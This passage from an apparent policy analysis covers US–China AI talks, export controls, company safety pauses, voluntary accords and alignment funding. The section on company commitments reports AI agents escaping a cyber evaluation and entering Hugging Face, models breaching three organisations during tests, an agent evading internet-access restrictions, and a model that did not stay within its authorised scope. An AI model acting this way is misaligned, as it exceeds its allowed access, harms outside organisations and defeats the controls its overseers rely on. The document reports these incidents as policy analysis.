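The United States holds the stronger position in advanced chips, and the Trump administration believes the country leads in AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP he thinks this confidence makes Trump more comfortable with talks. But Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. This fits the two AI Futures Project games, in which a worried leader obtained a deal and an unworried one refused one.

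Washington has been weakening China's position. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that renting had been on course to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. How much of this computing power China loses will depend on enforcement.

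Chip controls could make a deal harder to reach. In the earlier bargaining example where the US isn't worried and China insists on 30 points, their demands add up to 106 points, but only 100 are available. If the controls raise the American chance of winning from 80% to 90%, the US will want 9.5 points more, and the total rises to 115.5. A weaker China might lower its demands, but it might also try harder to build its own chips or look for ways to retaliate.

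Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits on Chinese development. MacCarthy and Schonander reject such a trade, and Bessent described the military understanding as separate from competition over AI. China threatened countermeasures but has so far responded with restraint, extending its suspension of a ban on exporting several critical minerals to the United States. Xi has domestic reasons to want calm ahead of a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. China's restraint helps keep the talks going, but it's evidence of an interest in stable trade rather than of a willingness to limit AI.

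### Modest exchange or negotiated limits

MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue should be a regular meeting of technical experts from both governments, not a negotiation. The experts would compare how they test models, contain them, and make them do what users intend. They would discuss cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open-source developers would be excluded. The two governments might set red lines later, once they had rebuilt a minimum of trust.

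Others want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would like agreements that put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a way to manage crises, with red lines on activities such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

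MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each country thought human control was in its own interest whatever the other did, and both said so at the same time. This approach takes little effort or trust, but it can only produce restraint that each side would choose anyway. Parallel statements aren't enough in an assurance game, because each side's restraint depends on the other's.

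Exchanges between technical experts could still change what governments believe. If shared testing convinced both governments that the danger was greater than they had thought, each would need less confidence in the other before holding back. Comparing test methods also reveals less about who is ahead than comparing models would. But experts can only change governments' beliefs if political leaders listen to them.

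Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concentrates on this weakness. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test advanced models usually can't make decisions about them, and the people with authority can't evaluate the models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, has the government's largest pool of expertise in testing AI but doesn't control releases. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In China, several ministries and a network of technical institutes have an interest in AI, but no body is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of the most advanced models.

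The first official dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, suffered from this problem. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade and politics. Asia Society says the Americans were generalists too, and that the channel ended with the change of president. Senior officials run the new dialogue, which should give it more authority. But Asia Society notes that the Treasury hasn't traditionally worked on AI and that Bessent's staff is small. Holding the talks within the trade mechanism also makes it harder to keep AI safety separate from disputes over chips and tariffs.

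Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, argues from a Chinese perspective for cooperation that in some respects goes further than the Brookings proposal. He wants China and the United States to see themselves as sharing risks as well as competing. They could agree on how to classify dangerous systems, persuade other nuclear powers to adopt the rule on human control, and extend it to other strategic weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is a step in that direction. But Sun doesn't expect much transparency about nuclear weapons soon, because verification is difficult and trust is low. Xiao also says that Washington would have to stop treating China exclusively as a rival, which the Americans might take as a demand to relax their controls first.

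These ideas draw on talks that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have held since October 2019. By June 2026, participants had met 14 times, discussed crises and risks, and published three reports on AI terminology. Such talks can show whether two experts mean the same thing by "loss of control", but they don't put anyone under pressure to keep or break a promise. A joint exercise could create that pressure, and having Chinese players in the Chinese roles would also avoid the casting problem in Intelligence Rising.

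Governments may have less time than this gradual approach needs. The first meeting came about four months after the May agreement. Asia Society expects a flexible set of technical channels, political oversight and confidence-building measures to take at least one to two years to emerge, and expects them to cover loss of control only in its most optimistic scenario. That could be fast enough if superintelligence is years away, but would be far too slow if it is nine months away, as at the start of the AI Futures Project's exercise. Trump also had only two years left in office in November 2026, and his successor could drop the dialogue, as happened with the Geneva channel.

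### Who can tell a company to stop

The American government can intervene quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government ordered restrictions on foreign access to both models under export control law, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable but continued to limit the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. The American president may therefore have more power over companies than the presidents in Intelligence Rising, who often had to bargain with them.

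But this power only covers who may use a model, so a company can keep developing a system it isn't allowed to release abroad. The government still relies on companies' consent to evaluate models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have voluntary testing arrangements with CAISI. A June 2026 executive order also encourages developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release so it can test their cyber capabilities.

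The Chinese government probably has more authority over companies and could order one to stop work on its next model, but it couldn't recall copies of models already released. Almost all Chinese models are open source, so people can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. Because of this limit, which the games mostly leave out, an agreement would have to cover models before their release. This is one reason Abiri's suggested topic matters.

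### What the companies have promised

In 2026 two companies also chose to hold back models over safety concerns, which no team in Intelligence Rising had done with a finished system. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised.

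These decisions were easier than the one teams face at the end of the game. Anthropic still gave Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which helps them find and repair weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI already had an earlier version of Astra on the market. Neither company was giving up control of the future to a rival, as a team in Intelligence Rising may fear it is doing by waiting.

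OpenAI also paused some training after its agents broke out of a cyber evaluation in July and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause on training and running its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

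Each company was responding to failures of its own systems. An AI company whose agents attack outsiders can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it may have good reason to stop even if its rivals continue. The pauses are therefore some evidence that companies will act on an early warning, but not that rivals can agree to slow down together.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to that on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development needed to be paced and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.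 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety and security reasons.

The companies found it easiest to agree to let in evaluators, the step that requires the least sacrifice. A company can do this and keep racing, while coordination on pace would require it to trust its competitors and might conflict with antitrust law. Still, evaluators could make later coordination easier, because a company has more reason to believe its rivals' claims about their progress if it knows they have independent observers.

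Anthropic's history illustrates why unilateral promises are fragile. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the logic of the race models. When several companies are close together, none has such a lead, so Anthropic could continue development under the policy when a race is most dangerous.

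On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It concerns how companies supervise themselves, and that supervision could help enforce limits if governments later agreed on them.

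### What is binding and what outsiders can check

| Commitment | Legally binding? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No treaty | They can see whether meetings happen, but not which incidents a government conceals |
| Human involvement in military decisions | No, and not in a written statement | Neither government has announced a method |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Yes, if they have full access and freedom to publish |
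| Training pauses | No | Outsiders largely depend on what the companies disclose |
| White House accord | No | Partly, through the external auditors |
| Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause | No, and withdrawn | The written policy was public, but outsiders couldn't see all the safeguards |
| US export controls | Yes | Partly, but smuggling and remote access are hard to detect |

The export controls are the only measures in this table with the force of law, and they are part of the race rather than an agreement to restrain it. The commitments that come closest to restraining it depend on the goodwill of those who made them.

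The military understanding would be particularly hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human participation is enough. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is formally involved, but an inspector would have trouble distinguishing a rushed approval from a careful decision from outside, and neither military is likely to let a rival watch.

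Inspecting large training runs would be more practical, but changes in the chip trade are making it harder. Smuggled chips wouldn't appear in a registry. Bessent says China is developing its own chips and so has ordered few of the American ones it can still buy. If that continues, inspectors will need cooperation from Chinese manufacturers as well as sales records from American ones. Export controls may slow China's progress but also reduce what Washington can learn about it.

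### Who pays for alignment research

The best-known joint fund is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI would contribute £5.6 million and that the total had reached £27 million. Direct competitors are therefore paying into the same fund, and researchers anywhere can use what it publishes.

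A government created the fund and each company decided separately to join, with no need for a treaty. In that respect the fund resembles the published research in the three-team example. It also avoids the argument over who should go first. But £27 million is a small sum for companies that train the most advanced models, and contributing doesn't require them to slow down.

Rival companies have made at least one direct arrangement. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. This was closer to a negotiated exchange than the British fund is, because each company had to give a competitor access. The arrangement covered testing and had no shared budget, but it showed that competitors can inspect each other's systems without handing over the models.

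Companies' internal spending on alignment is much harder to establish, partly because they can define alignment work differently and some of it also improves their products. Even a specific promise can be hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received that share.

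The United States and China have not yet set up a joint budget for alignment. Bessent expected the November talks to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander suggest also sharing alignment methods and working together on the unsolved problem of making open-source models secure. Both governments could do this without settling who leads the race, although American officials would have to be comfortable with making Chinese models more reliable.
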